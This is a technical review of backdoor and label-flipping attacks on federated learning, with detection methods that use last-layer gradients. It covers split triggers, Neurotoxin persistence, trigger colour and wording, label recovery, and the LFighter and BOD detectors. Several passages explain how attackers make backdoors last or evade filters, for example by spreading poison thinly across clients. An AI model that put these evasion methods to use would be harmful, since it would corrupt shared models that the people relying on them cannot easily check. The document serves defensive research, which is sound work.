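Malicious clients can also split the trigger among themselves. Xie, Huang and colleagues (not the Xie who wrote *Fall of Empires*) introduced the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020. Each malicious client trains with only one piece of a pattern, and the attacker later puts the whole pattern on an input. The researchers reported that this backdoor worked better, lasted longer and was less conspicuous than one planted by a single attacker using the whole pattern. DBA became a standard test for defences.

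In that comparison, DBA not only splits the trigger but also uses four attackers instead of one, and four attackers send more poisoned updates. Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of such attacks and found none that compared a split trigger with the full trigger when used by the same attackers.

They ran the missing comparison in three versions. In each of 200 rounds, the server randomly drew ten of 100 clients with label skew. In the first version, one malicious client used the full trigger, which was four short bars in a corner of the image. In the second, four malicious clients used the full trigger. In the third, the same four clients used one bar each.

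Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every run of every configuration, on average by 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points with four attackers and by up to 83.4 points with 14. In comparisons where the split-trigger and whole-trigger attacks had been tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's original design, in which the attackers send scaled updates one after another. A hundred rounds after the attack, the attackers with the split trigger retained 8.5 points more ASR than a single attacker who had attacked once, which matches the original claim. But four attackers with the full trigger retained 22.8 points more than that single attacker. One attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so the advantage over a single attack came from the number of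 malicious updates.

Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. DBA places its bars within a few pixels of each other, and with this layout on CIFAR-10, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the full one after 100 honest rounds. With the same bars in the four corners of the image, the split trigger was 16.6 points ahead. The corner layout also did better on a second network, on greyscale CIFAR-10 and on photographs of traffic signs. Moving the bars to the corners changed both their positions and the distance between them, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

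When a model learns a trigger from separate pieces, one piece alone can activate the backdoor. In the typical split-trigger model, the best single piece achieved 86% of the full trigger's attack success rate (ASR), compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. In 19 of 60 split-trigger models, one piece alone reached an ASR of 80% or more. A defender who tests only the full trigger can therefore misjudge which patterns activate the backdoor. Lian and colleagues checked 15 defence and attack papers, and none had reported whether single pieces still worked.

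Splitting the trigger did not make the updates harder to filter. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger's ASR was between 3% and 9% under three filtering defences, including MultiKrum, compared with between 9% and 28% for the full trigger. The experiments used small patterns on images, with five runs per configuration, and the researchers added the corner layout after seeing the main results.

### Why backdoors fade

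After the malicious clients leave, the backdoor fades because nobody trains it any more and honest clients keep changing the weights it depends on. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, and it happens faster when honest clients have correctly labelled examples of similar inputs. In the car experiments, the green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect this is because green cars look more like the cars honest clients already had.

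Timing also matters because honest updates early in training are large and agree on basic features, so they quickly overwrite a backdoor. In the word-prediction experiment, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last. By then, honest updates mostly reflected individual users' peculiarities and cancelled each other out.

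Word predictors are especially prone to lasting backdoors. About 94% of the weights in this model were embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. So if the trigger sentence is rare, honest clients seldom change the weights it depends on.

Neurotoxin, an attack that Zhang, Panda and colleagues published in 2022, applies the same idea to any network. Most of the change from honest training occurs in a small number of parameters. As Zhang and colleagues explain in their benchmark, the attacker identifies the parameters that honest clients change least and puts the backdoor there, so that later training is unlikely to overwrite it. The malicious client also limits the length of its update.

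Later attacks have adopted the idea, but its benefit depends on the setting. When Lian and colleagues added their own version of Neurotoxin to a single attacker, the attack did worse than it had without it. They caution that their version may underperform the original Neurotoxin, partly because it estimated the direction of honest updates from the previous global update.

Other attacks use more clients or overlapping trigger pieces. One attack from 2024 gives 14 malicious clients different combinations of four trigger pieces. After 120 rounds with only honest clients, its attack success rate (ASR) was 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. Lian and colleagues found that overlap helped on CIFAR-10 even with four clients, where overlapping pieces retained 10 to 14 points more ASR after 100 honest rounds than pieces that didn't overlap. Of the 19 studies they examined,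 12 report no results on persistence after the attackers stop.

### How much depends on the trigger

The size of the update an attacker needs depends on the trigger and on the word the model must predict after it. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" halved the length to 26.7, because a rare trigger interferes with fewer ordinary sentences. Changing "delicious" in the original sentence to the rarer "palatable" raised the length to 89.5, while changing it to the common "amazing" lowered it to 37.3, because the model already tends to predict common words. Five of their ten trigger sentences required an update longer than the clipping bound of 15, so testing only those five would have made clipping look much more effective than testing the other five.

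For images, even the colour of the trigger makes a difference. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) trained a model to classify celebrity photographs by hair colour. Two of the ten clients were malicious. They used an image editor to add black or white face masks or sunglasses to some of their pictures, keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible, and labelled these pictures with the wrong hair colour. Triggered pictures made up 300 of the 1,000 samples on each malicious client, a poison rate of 30%.

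The table gives the ASR for each combination. In the MultiKrum columns, the attackers also used a stronger training method, which kept their updates close to the global model and relied on parameters that matter less to honest training.

| Attacker's target | Accessory | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, MultiKrum | White, MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | Mask | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
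| Blond | Sunglasses | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Black | Mask | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Black | Sunglasses | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

In all eight comparisons, white accessories worked better when the target was blond hair, and black ones worked better when it was black hair. Herath and colleagues report a gain of about 3 to 7 percentage points, although the differences in their tables range from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest difference is the least reliable, because the attack success rate for the black mask under MultiKrum had a standard deviation of 35 points.

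The likely explanation is that a light-coloured accessory already pushes the model slightly towards "blond", so the attack has to change the model less. Herath and colleagues don't report how often a model without a backdoor makes the same mistakes, so part of the difference could come from the accessory itself. The columns also don't isolate the effect of MultiKrum, because the attack changed along with the defence. They show that MultiKrum failed to stop this attack with any of the four accessories, and that a benchmark with a single trigger colour can understate the ASR by several points.

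## What does the last layer reveal about a client's training data?

A malicious client usually plants an error by training on false labels, and labels enter the training calculation at the last layer. The gradient there is simple enough that a server can estimate from the update alone which labels a client trained on and in what proportions, but it is much harder to tell whether those labels were correct.

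### The gradient of the last layer

Classifiers usually train by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For an example labelled with class $k$, the loss is $L = -\ln p_k$, which is close to 0 when the model gives class $k$ a probability close to 1. Substituting the softmax formula for $p_k$ gives

$$L = -z_k + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to the score $z_r$ of any class $r$. The second term gives $e^{z_r}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_r$. The first gives −1 if $r$ is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. If $y_r$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, the derivative is $p_r - y_r$, the error in the predicted probability. Since $z_r = a_r \cdot h + b_r$, the gradients for the bias and the row of weights are

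$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_r} = p_r - y_r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_r} = (p_r - y_r)\,h$$

In the earlier softmax example, the probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the label is the second class, the bias gradients are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. Gradient descent moves each bias against its gradient, so the second bias rises and the other two fall.

Over a client's whole dataset, the bias gradient is the mean of these errors:

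$$g_r = \bar{p}_r - q_r$$

Here $\bar{p}_r$ is the average probability the model gives to class $r$, and $q_r$ is the share of the client's examples labelled $r$. The bias rises if the class is more common among the client's labels than the model predicts.

*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) derives the same gradients as the basis for a detector, but its equation 9 gives the bias gradient as 0 instead of $p_r$ for every class except the labelled one. The zero is probably a misprint, because the equation for the weights includes $p_r$ and the text describes the other biases as moving in the opposite direction to the labelled class's bias. Both equations also contain a factor of 1/ln 10, which is correct only if the loss uses base-10 logarithms. This factor changes the size of the gradients but not their pattern.

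### Recovering a client's label mixture

The signs of the last layer's bias gradients reveal the label of a single example, because only the labelled class has a negative gradient. *EC-LDA* (2025) credits iDLG, a 2020 method, with first extracting a label from the signs of the output layer's gradients, with a 100% success rate if the activation function is nonnegative. A federated client, however, sends the sum of the updates from many training steps on many examples.

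Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, worked out the expected bias update for this case:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b_r] = \eta R\Big(q_r \sum_c E_c - E_r\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $R$ is the number of passes over the client's data, and $E_r$ is the average probability the model gives class $r$ on examples of other classes. In an untrained model with $C$ classes, every $E_r$ is $1/C$ and the formula reduces to $\eta R(q_r - 1/C)$.

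Chen and Vikalo used the bias updates to pick clients with balanced data. In a CIFAR-10 test in which most clients had extreme label skew, the model reached 60% accuracy in 123 rounds, compared with 898 when the server picked clients at random. They argued that the exact label mixture stayed private because the server knew neither $q_r$ nor $E_r$.

That protection is weak, because a server with a few labelled examples of its own can run them through the global model to estimate the errors. Chen and Vikalo (2024) did this in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*. Their server has the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local passes. It uses least squares to find the label counts that best fit the bias update. When there are several passes, it also simulates how the errors change during local training.

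| Setting | Share of labels recovered |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, one local pass | 99.6–100% |
| Untrained model, ten local passes | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest label skew tested | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, weakest label skew tested | 93% |
| Strong momentum, three datasets | 88–93% |
| Global model at 80% accuracy | about 80% |

The server had 100 labelled examples per class, but cutting this to five lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points. Label skew didn't hurt the recovery.

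Accuracy falls as the model improves because the gradients shrink and noise matters more. For a model with 90% training accuracy, the paper reports 75.6%, 83.3% and 72.6% on three datasets. It attributes these figures to a rival method, but this must be a mistake, because it also reports that the rival is 17.3 points behind on the second dataset, which would put the better method above 100%.

*Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024) first looks for classes that the client doesn't have. If a client has no examples of class $r$, then $y_r$ is always 0 and every example pushes the bias for that class down. If the features are never negative, no example can raise any weight in that class's row either. The server then trains the global model on a few examples of each remaining class (two can be enough), records how the last layer changes, and looks for the mixture of these changes that best matches the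 client's update. On five image datasets, the method identified every missing class, and when no class was missing, its estimate of each class's share was off by less than 5 percentage points.

Averaging several clients' last layers hides some of this information. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) recovered label counts from an averaged last layer with 83.3% accuracy for two clients and 75.0% for five or ten. A few confidently misclassified examples dominated the gradients, as expected from the factor $p_r - y_r$, so the attack revealed which classes were present more reliably than how common they were. According to *Whispers of Data* (2025), methods that infer the label mixture from the output layer fail when clients add noise for differential privacy.

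A client can reveal the mix of labels in its training data without sending any weights. In federated distillation, clients share their models' class scores on public examples, and *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) infers the mix from the bias in those scores. Other methods infer it from last-layer gradients, and *Fed-Listing* (2026) extends this approach to networks that classify graphs.

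Most of these papers treat the server as the attacker and the client as the victim. A server can use the same methods to look for malicious clients. However, those methods recover the labels used in training, so a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign counts as a speed-limit sign.

### An example with ten classes

If an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every input, an honest client with 10% of its data in each class has a bias gradient of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for every class.

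A backdoor client starts with the same balanced data, adds a trigger to 20% of its samples, drawn evenly from all classes, and gives them all the target label. This raises the target class from 10% to 28% of the data and lowers every other class from 10% to 8%. The bias gradient is 0.1 − 0.28 = −0.18 for the target class and 0.1 − 0.08 = +0.02 for each other class.

| Client | Share labelled as target | Share of each other class | Bias gradient, target | Bias gradient, each other class |
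|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, balanced | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor, poison rate 20% | 28% | 8% | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Honest, skewed | 28% | 8% | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Backdoor, poison rate 1% | 10.9% | 9.9% | −0.009 | +0.001 |

An honest client that has more examples of the target class produces the same bias gradients as the backdoor client. Measuring the gradients more precisely can't distinguish the two clients, because this model makes the same prediction for every input and the bias gradients depend only on the label counts.

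At a poison rate of 1%, a backdoor would be hard to detect even if the server assumed balanced data. If an honest client draws 1,000 examples at random from a balanced population, the share of any one class varies with a standard deviation of about 0.0095. The backdoor's effect on the target is 0.009, which is less than one standard deviation. At a poison rate of 20%, the effect is about 19 standard deviations.

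### What the weight rows add

The weight gradients contain the features as well as the errors, so they can differ when the biases match. Let $\mu_c$ be the average features of class $c$, and suppose that the trigger adds a vector $\tau$ to the features of any input. In the example above, one small step moves the target's row of weights in these directions:

$$\text{honest, skewed:}\quad 0.252\,\mu_t - 0.008\sum_{c \ne t}\mu_c$$

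$$\text{backdoor:}\quad 0.09\,\mu_t + 0.01\sum_{c \ne t}\mu_c + 0.18\,\tau$$

The honest client moves the row strongly towards the features of real target examples. The backdoor client moves it mainly towards whatever features the trigger adds. It also moves the row towards the features of real target examples, but only about a third as far as the honest client does, and slightly towards the features of every other class.

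Dividing a row's update by its bias update removes the overall scale and leaves a weighted combination of features. Chen and Vikalo use this ratio to estimate a client's average features. For the backdoor client here, the ratio for the target class contains $\tau$ at full strength.

The features determine whether the server can use the difference. If an untrained feature extractor barely distinguishes the classes, the $\mu_c$ are nearly equal and the two rows differ mainly by the trigger. The server isn't given $\tau$, so it has to detect it as something that honest data wouldn't produce. If the trigger resembles a feature of the target class, $\tau$ may point in much the same direction as $\mu_t$.

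### Why honest bias updates sum to zero

The ten bias gradients in every row of the table add up to zero. This follows from the derivation. For any example, the probabilities $p_r$ add up to 1 and so do the label entries $y_r$, so the errors add up to 1 − 1 = 0. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), every step is a multiple of an average of such gradients. The whole bias update therefore satisfies

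$$\sum_r \Delta b_r = 0$$

regardless of the client's data, learning rate or number of steps. The same is true of the weights that connect any one feature to all the classes, because their gradients are the same errors multiplied by that feature. In the MNIST network with 512 features and ten classes, the update of the last layer has to satisfy 513 such equations.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, trace this property to a symmetry. Adding the same number to every bias leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the loss has no slope in that direction. They show that each symmetry of this kind keeps some quantity constant when training steps are infinitely small, but that the finite steps used in practice can change that quantity. Under plain SGD, the sum of the biases stays constant even with finite steps, because the changes to the biases in each step sum to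 exactly zero.

A random upload almost always breaks the zero-sum rule. If a client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of ten biases, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.032, whereas an honest client's sum would differ from zero only by rounding error. A server could detect such noise by adding up the biases, but an attacker could pass this check by subtracting the noise's average from each noise value.

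Poisoned training satisfies the zero-sum rule without any such adjustment, because a false label is still one label and the entries $y_r$ still add up to 1. Model replacement enlarges the update but leaves the sum at zero, so an update that passed before scaling still passes. Reversing the honest average or copying an honest client also preserves the zero sum. A Little Is Enough breaks the rule if it raises every bias by $z$ standard deviations. With ten biases, each with a standard deviation of 0.04, the sum would be $0.4z$.

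The rule depends on how clients train:

- **Momentum** preserves it if the momentum starts at zero, because each step is then a weighted sum of gradients that each sum to zero. Chen and Vikalo found that momentum changes only a positive constant in their formula for the expected bias update. The same is true of FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises distance from the global model.
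- **Weight decay**, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, breaks it unless the global model's biases already sum to zero. After $K$ steps of SGD with decay rate $\lambda$, the bias updates sum to $-[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^K]\sum_r b_r$. The server can calculate this value if it knows the settings. With biases that sum to 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01, a decay rate of 0.0005 and 100 steps, it is only about −0.00025.
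- **Adam**, a popular optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size, breaks it outright. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. The skewed honest client in the table would raise the target's bias by $\eta$ and lower the other nine by $\eta$ each, for a sum of $-8\eta$.

*Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) distinguishes between the symmetries of a loss function and the learning rules that break them, and Adam is one such rule. A server that enforced the zero sum would reject honest clients that use Adam, as well as those that add noise for differential privacy.

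### How the signal changes as the model learns

Now suppose the global model classifies clean examples almost perfectly. On those examples, $p_r$ is close to $y_r$, so the gradient is close to zero for any label mixture. The skewed honest client's gradient, which was −0.18 on the untrained model, is now near 0.

A malicious client then starts to train a backdoor that turns class $s$ into class $t$. The model still ignores the trigger, so it gives class $s$ a probability of almost 1 on examples labelled $t$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the client's data is poisoned and the model already gives $t$ a probability $a$ on those examples, with the rest on $s$, the bias gradients are

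$$g_s = +\varepsilon(1-a), \qquad g_t = -\varepsilon(1-a)$$

At a poison rate of 20%, a new backdoor gives +0.2 on $s$ and −0.2 on $t$, so the client's update lowers the bias for $s$ and raises the bias for $t$ by the same amount. These values shrink to +0.02 and −0.02 when $a$ reaches 0.9, and to zero once the model has fully learned the backdoor.

A backdoor that draws evenly from all classes produces bias gradients of −0.18 for the target class and +0.02 for each other class, as in the untrained model. The honest client with skewed data no longer produces the same gradients as the backdoor, so the bias gradients are most informative after the model has learned its ordinary task and before it has learned the backdoor.

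Real models make mistakes on clean data, which reduces the advantage. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. The honest client with 28% of the target class then has a gradient of −0.02 on the target, about the same as for a 20% backdoor that is 90% learned. If the backdoor has a single source class, the positive values still differ. The backdoor client has +0.02 on that class alone, while the honest client has about +0.002 on each of the other nine classes.

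In *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021), Bilgin measured how the signal fades on CIFAR-10. One of ten clients labelled striped cars as birds, with a poison rate of one third. The only abnormal changes were in the last layer's biases. In the first rounds, the malicious client's largest bias change stood out clearly from the honest clients', but the difference shrank and disappeared by about round 7. With two malicious clients, each at half the poison rate, it disappeared by about round 5.

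Some of Bilgin's results fit the formula well. When all the malicious client's data were poisoned, its bias changes stayed large in every round, and the shared model never properly learned the backdoor. At a poison rate of 2%, the changes were much smaller. With a higher learning rate, the malicious client's bias changes rose and fell sharply. Bilgin attributes this to a cycle in which the malicious client contributes little once the model has learned the backdoor, honest clients then weaken the backdoor, and the malicious client's error grows again.

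The formula fits the main experiment less well. The shared model had hardly learned the backdoor, so $a$ was still low and the formula predicts a lasting difference, but the signal faded. Bilgin attributes the fading partly to convergence between the local and shared models, and partly to the malicious client's clean examples, whose errors shrink as the model improves. However, those examples can't cancel the error on the poisoned third. The signal may also have faded because the malicious client had copied a few images many times. As the feature extractor improved, the client may have fitted these images in fewer steps and mostly through the weights, which the single-step formula doesn't capture.

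Bilgin concludes that a server has to catch the anomaly while the attacker is inserting the backdoor, because a client that only maintains an existing backdoor may no longer stand out.

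## Can a server find poisoned clients as outliers in the last layer?

If most clients are honest, a server can look for clients whose last layers changed differently from the rest. Comparing only last layers takes less computation, because the last layer may have only a few thousand parameters in a model with millions. The last layer is also where false labels enter the calculation of the update. How well this works depends on how much honest updates vary and how long the false labels keep producing an unusual update.

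### A detector tested on random uploads

*Efficient detection of Byzantine attacks in federated learning using last layer biases* (Jebreel, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that uses only the last layer's biases to find clients that send random updates. In tests of two models, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as existing methods and much faster.

The result shows that a server can recognise noise using about ten numbers per client. This is plausible because an honest client's bias changes depend on its labels and the model's errors, while random numbers depend on neither. But the test is weak evidence that a server can detect poisoned training. As calculated earlier, poisoning 1% of a client's data can change its bias gradients by less than the ordinary variation between honest clients, so a detector that catches every random upload could still miss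 such a client in most rounds.

Two years later, the same four researchers (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) noted in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* that their earlier last-layer detector covered only attacks on the update itself, with data spread evenly across clients. The earlier work therefore does not show how many honest clients with unusual data such a detector would flag.

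### Label flipping leaves a lasting difference

Suppose a client has balanced data in ten classes and relabels all its dogs as cats, a poison rate of 10%. If the global model already recognises dogs, the gradient is about +0.1 for the dog bias and −0.1 for the cat bias. An honest client's gradients are near zero for both. The gradients for the two classes' weight rows also have opposite signs, because they are the same values multiplied by the features of dogs.

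Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested this attack on CIFAR-10 in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. There were 50 clients with evenly distributed data, and the server picked five in each of 200 rounds. Without an attack, the model recognised 69.2% of dogs. With 10% of clients malicious, this fell by 7.9 percentage points, and with 30% malicious it fell by 49.5 points. With 40% malicious, the model recognised no dogs at all, but its overall accuracy dropped only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

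The attack did much more damage when malicious clients had taken part recently. The final model recognised 57.5% of dogs if at least one malicious client was in the last round, and 73.1% if none was. When the attack stopped at round 75, the model recovered, because honest clients kept undoing the error by training on correctly labelled dogs. Malicious clients therefore had to keep reintroducing the error, which helps a detector because the unusual gradient returns each time.

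To find the malicious clients, Tolpegin and colleagues take the row of last-layer weights for the suspected source class from each client's model. They subtract the corresponding global weights, standardise the results and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Two of these directions are enough to plot each client's contribution as a point. As printed, the algorithm subtracts the new global model, which is the average of the round's client models, rather than the model the clients received. This removes the change that all clients share, which may help explain why updates from 190 rounds could be shown in one plot.

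Malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate groups on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whether 2%, 4%, 10% or 20% of clients were malicious. At 2%, the one malicious client contributed about 19 of the 950 updates in the plot. But a server partway through training would have fewer points to work with. Tolpegin and colleagues give no detection rate, false positive rate or rule for dividing the points. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it has to repeat the procedure for every class.

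### LFighter

Jebreel and colleagues automated these decisions in a 2022 paper. Their method takes its name from the journal version, *LFighter* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024). When clients have fairly similar data, LFighter works as follows.

1. The server subtracts each client's model from the global model, divides by the learning rate and keeps only the last layer.
2. For each class, it measures the length of that class's part of the gradient and adds up the lengths across clients. The two classes with the largest totals are the suspected source and target.
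3. It takes the parameters for those two classes from every client and splits the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.
4. It gives each group a score and leaves the group with the lower score out of the average.

If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the gradients of clients $i$ and $j$, and $N$ is the number of clients, the score of group $C$ is

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in C}\max_{j \in C}\theta_{ij}$$

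A group gets a low score if it is small or its members point in similar directions. Suppose six of 20 clients are malicious, with largest angles of 40° within their group, while the honest clients have largest angles of 90°. The malicious group scores 12 and the honest group 63. With ten clients in each group, the scores are 20 and 45, so the server still removes the malicious group. But because the groups are now the same size, this depends on the malicious clients being more alike than the honest ones.

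To justify using only two classes, Jebreel and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 client twice from the same starting point, first with the original labels and then with its cat images relabelled as dogs. The model was ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters.

| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
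| Last layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Source and target classes | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| Other eight classes | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

The last-layer figures support the design, but the figures for the whole update are harder to interpret. If Jebreel and colleagues divided by the learning rate of 0.01, as in their algorithm, then a length of 351,123 means that the average parameter moved by about 1, far more than a weight normally moves in a few passes of training. The calculation may also have included the running averages and batch counters that ResNet18 stores in its normalisation layers. These would be nearly the same in both versions of the client, which would push the angle towards zero even if the trained weights differed more.

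The experiments used 100 clients for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10, with up to half of them malicious. The MNIST test with evenly distributed data was too easy to be very informative, since most defences worked with up to 40% malicious clients and even plain averaging did well. CIFAR-10 was harder, but with evenly distributed data LFighter removed every malicious client and kept every honest one, even when half the clients were malicious. With moderate label skew, it kept the accuracy on dogs steadier than the alternatives did. With half the clients malicious, the standard deviation of that accuracy over training was 17% of its mean, compared with 38% for plain averaging and 54% for MultiKrum. For plain averaging without an attack, it was 14%.

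The grouping step can exclude honest clients, a drawback that these results don't measure. K-means makes two groups whether or not anyone is attacking, and the server then drops one of them, so it excludes at least one client even when all are honest. A client alone in its group always scores zero, because there is no other member to form an angle with, so the server could drop an honest client with very unusual data and keep a less unusual attacker. Accuracy on the source class was as stable, or nearly as stable, as under plain averaging when there was no attack. This suggests that the shared model can usually tolerate the loss of a client, though the excluded client may still be worse off.

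When each client has only one class, Jebreel and colleagues switch to a method that sets the number of groups automatically. If two groups show their largest change in the same class, the server removes the smaller one, assuming there are fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class. On MNIST this gave no false positives, but each class had about ten clients. The method also removes any client that fits no group, so it could remove a hospital that is the only one treating some disease. The server also needs a way to choose between the two versions. The paper suggests looking at a plot, examining the signs of the bias gradients or asking the clients which classes they have, although a malicious client can lie.

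Jebreel and colleagues left backdoors to future work. *FL-Defender* (2022) covers both backdoors and label flipping by comparing the directions of clients' last-layer gradients and giving less weight to clients that deviate. Like LFighter, it must handle the many last-layer parameters unrelated to the attack. *Edge-Assisted Label-Flipping Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2024) also uses last-layer gradients, but moves detection from the cloud to servers nearer the clients to reduce delays.

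### Backdoors can win the argument

Honest clients undo a backdoor much less than they undo a flipped label, and the unusual gradient disappears once the global model has learned the backdoor. In Bilgin's experiment, the anomaly in the last layer's biases faded by about round 7 with one malicious client and sooner with two. When five of the ten clients were malicious, their bias changes were indistinguishable from those of honest clients in every round.

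Bilgin's explanation is that the malicious clients were no longer a minority, so their behaviour was no longer abnormal. But the plots show how far each client moved from the global model it received, not how much it differed from other clients, so five clients with unusually large changes would still have stood out as a group.

The gradient formula offers a better explanation. Bilgin kept the total amount of poisoned data fixed, so each attacker's poison rate fell from one third with a single attacker to one fifteenth with five. Since the bias gradient is proportional to the poison rate, this drop alone cuts the gradient to a fifth. The shared model also learned the backdoor better with more attackers, which reduced the signal further. The formula doesn't explain why the signal faded with a single attacker, because the shared model had hardly learned that attacker's backdoor.

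An attacker with several clients can therefore spread the poisoned data thinly across them, which made the attack less visible and more effective in Bilgin's tests. Bilgin plotted the largest bias change for each client but didn't set a threshold or count detections, so it is unclear how well a server could have separated poisoned clients from honest ones in the early rounds.

### Bias Outlier Detection

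Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues built a working filter from the same signal in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*. Their Bias Outlier Detection (BOD) reads ten biases from a model with 537,610 parameters. In each round, the server does the following:

1. For each client, it computes four statistics of the ten bias updates: the minimum, the maximum, the standard deviation and the skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are.
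2. It sets a threshold for each statistic from that round's clients. The paper uses the 75th percentile for the minimum and the 50th for the other three.
3. It accepts a client if its minimum is above the threshold, its maximum is below the threshold, and either its standard deviation or its skewness is below the threshold.
4. It averages the accepted updates and ignores the rest.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker wanted the model to classify dogs marked with a small plus sign as horses. A malicious client's update lowers the dog bias and raises the horse bias, so its minimum and maximum are both unusually large in magnitude. Skewness helps less here, because one large fall and one equally large rise balance out. A client that relabelled pictures from all classes as horses would instead have one large rise and nine small falls, which gives a skewness of about 2.7 with the changes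 of +0.18 and −0.02 from the earlier example.

The paper describes the poisoned data as half the examples in the source class (about 5% of a balanced dataset) in one passage and as half of all local data in another. The first is more plausible, because the attacker only relabelled dogs as horses. Even at 5%, the attack would be easy to see at the start of training. If each of ten clients has 5,000 randomly drawn images, the share of any class varies with a standard deviation of about 0.004, while the relabelling shifts the dog and horse shares by 0.05 each.

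The table gives main-task accuracy followed by ASR when one of ten clients is malicious and the data is evenly distributed. The robust learning rate defence checks whether clients agree on the direction in which to change each parameter. Lockdown restricts each client to part of the network and prunes suspicious parameters.

| Data and model | Plain averaging | BOD | MultiKrum | Robust learning rate | Lockdown |
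|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | 79.5% / 91.0% | 73.7% / 8.3% | 79.5% / 99.8% | 54.1% / 3.6% | 53.7% / 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 85.1% / 43.2% | 77.9% / 12.4% | 76.1% / 47.7% | 57.5% / 8.0% | 85.1% / 6.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-style | 93.4% / 100.0% | 92.2% / 0.7% | 93.3% / 99.5% | 92.5% / 0.0% | 89.9% / 69.0% |

BOD stopped most of the attack on all three models. No other defense did this without losing much more accuracy on at least one of them. BOD still lowered accuracy by about 6 or 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and Lockdown had better accuracy and ASR on ResNet-9. Some of the remaining ASR may not come from the backdoor, since a model with 74% accuracy will mistake a few dogs for horses anyway. Wilkerson and colleagues don't report the ASR of a model trained without an attack.

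### How many honest clients does BOD reject?

The thresholds are a likely cause of the loss of accuracy. To pass the first test, a client's minimum has to be above the 75th percentile, so only about a quarter of clients can pass, which is at most three out of ten. If one of the ten is malicious, the server rejects at least six of the nine honest clients. That is a false positive rate of 67% or more, and the other tests can only raise it.

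This may be a misprint. Wilkerson and colleagues say the threshold is meant to exclude clients with abnormally large negative values, which would call for the 25th percentile. About three quarters of clients would then pass the first test. But the maximum must also be below the median, so even then the server keeps no more than half of all clients and rejects at least four of nine honest ones. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that BOD may exclude some honest clients, but they report accuracy and ASR instead of a false positive rate. Excluding honest clients may be acceptable if the only goal is a good model, but it clearly isn't if the server bans or stops paying the clients it flags.

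Because the thresholds are percentiles, these limits apply in every round, even those without an attacker. BOD is closer to a cautious way of choosing which updates to average than to a method for detecting whether an attack is happening.

### Split triggers and higher malicious shares

BOD also worked against a distributed backdoor on CIFAR-10, in which four of 40 clients each trained on part of the plus sign. The ASR fell from 66.0% to 4.5%, and accuracy fell from 78.7% to 72.8%. There is little reason to expect splitting the trigger to defeat a bias detector, because the false labels remain and the bias gradients depend on the trigger only through the model's predictions. MultiKrum lowered the ASR about as much, to 4.9%, and kept accuracy at 77.0%, so the experiment doesn't show much need for BOD against this attack.

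Detection was harder when clients had uneven data. Wilkerson and colleagues tested this on Federated EMNIST, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people and drawing 33 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 1s with a plus sign as 7s. When 10% of clients were malicious, BOD held the ASR to 0.84% with an accuracy of 94.2%, but the ASR was 98.7% when 30% were malicious.

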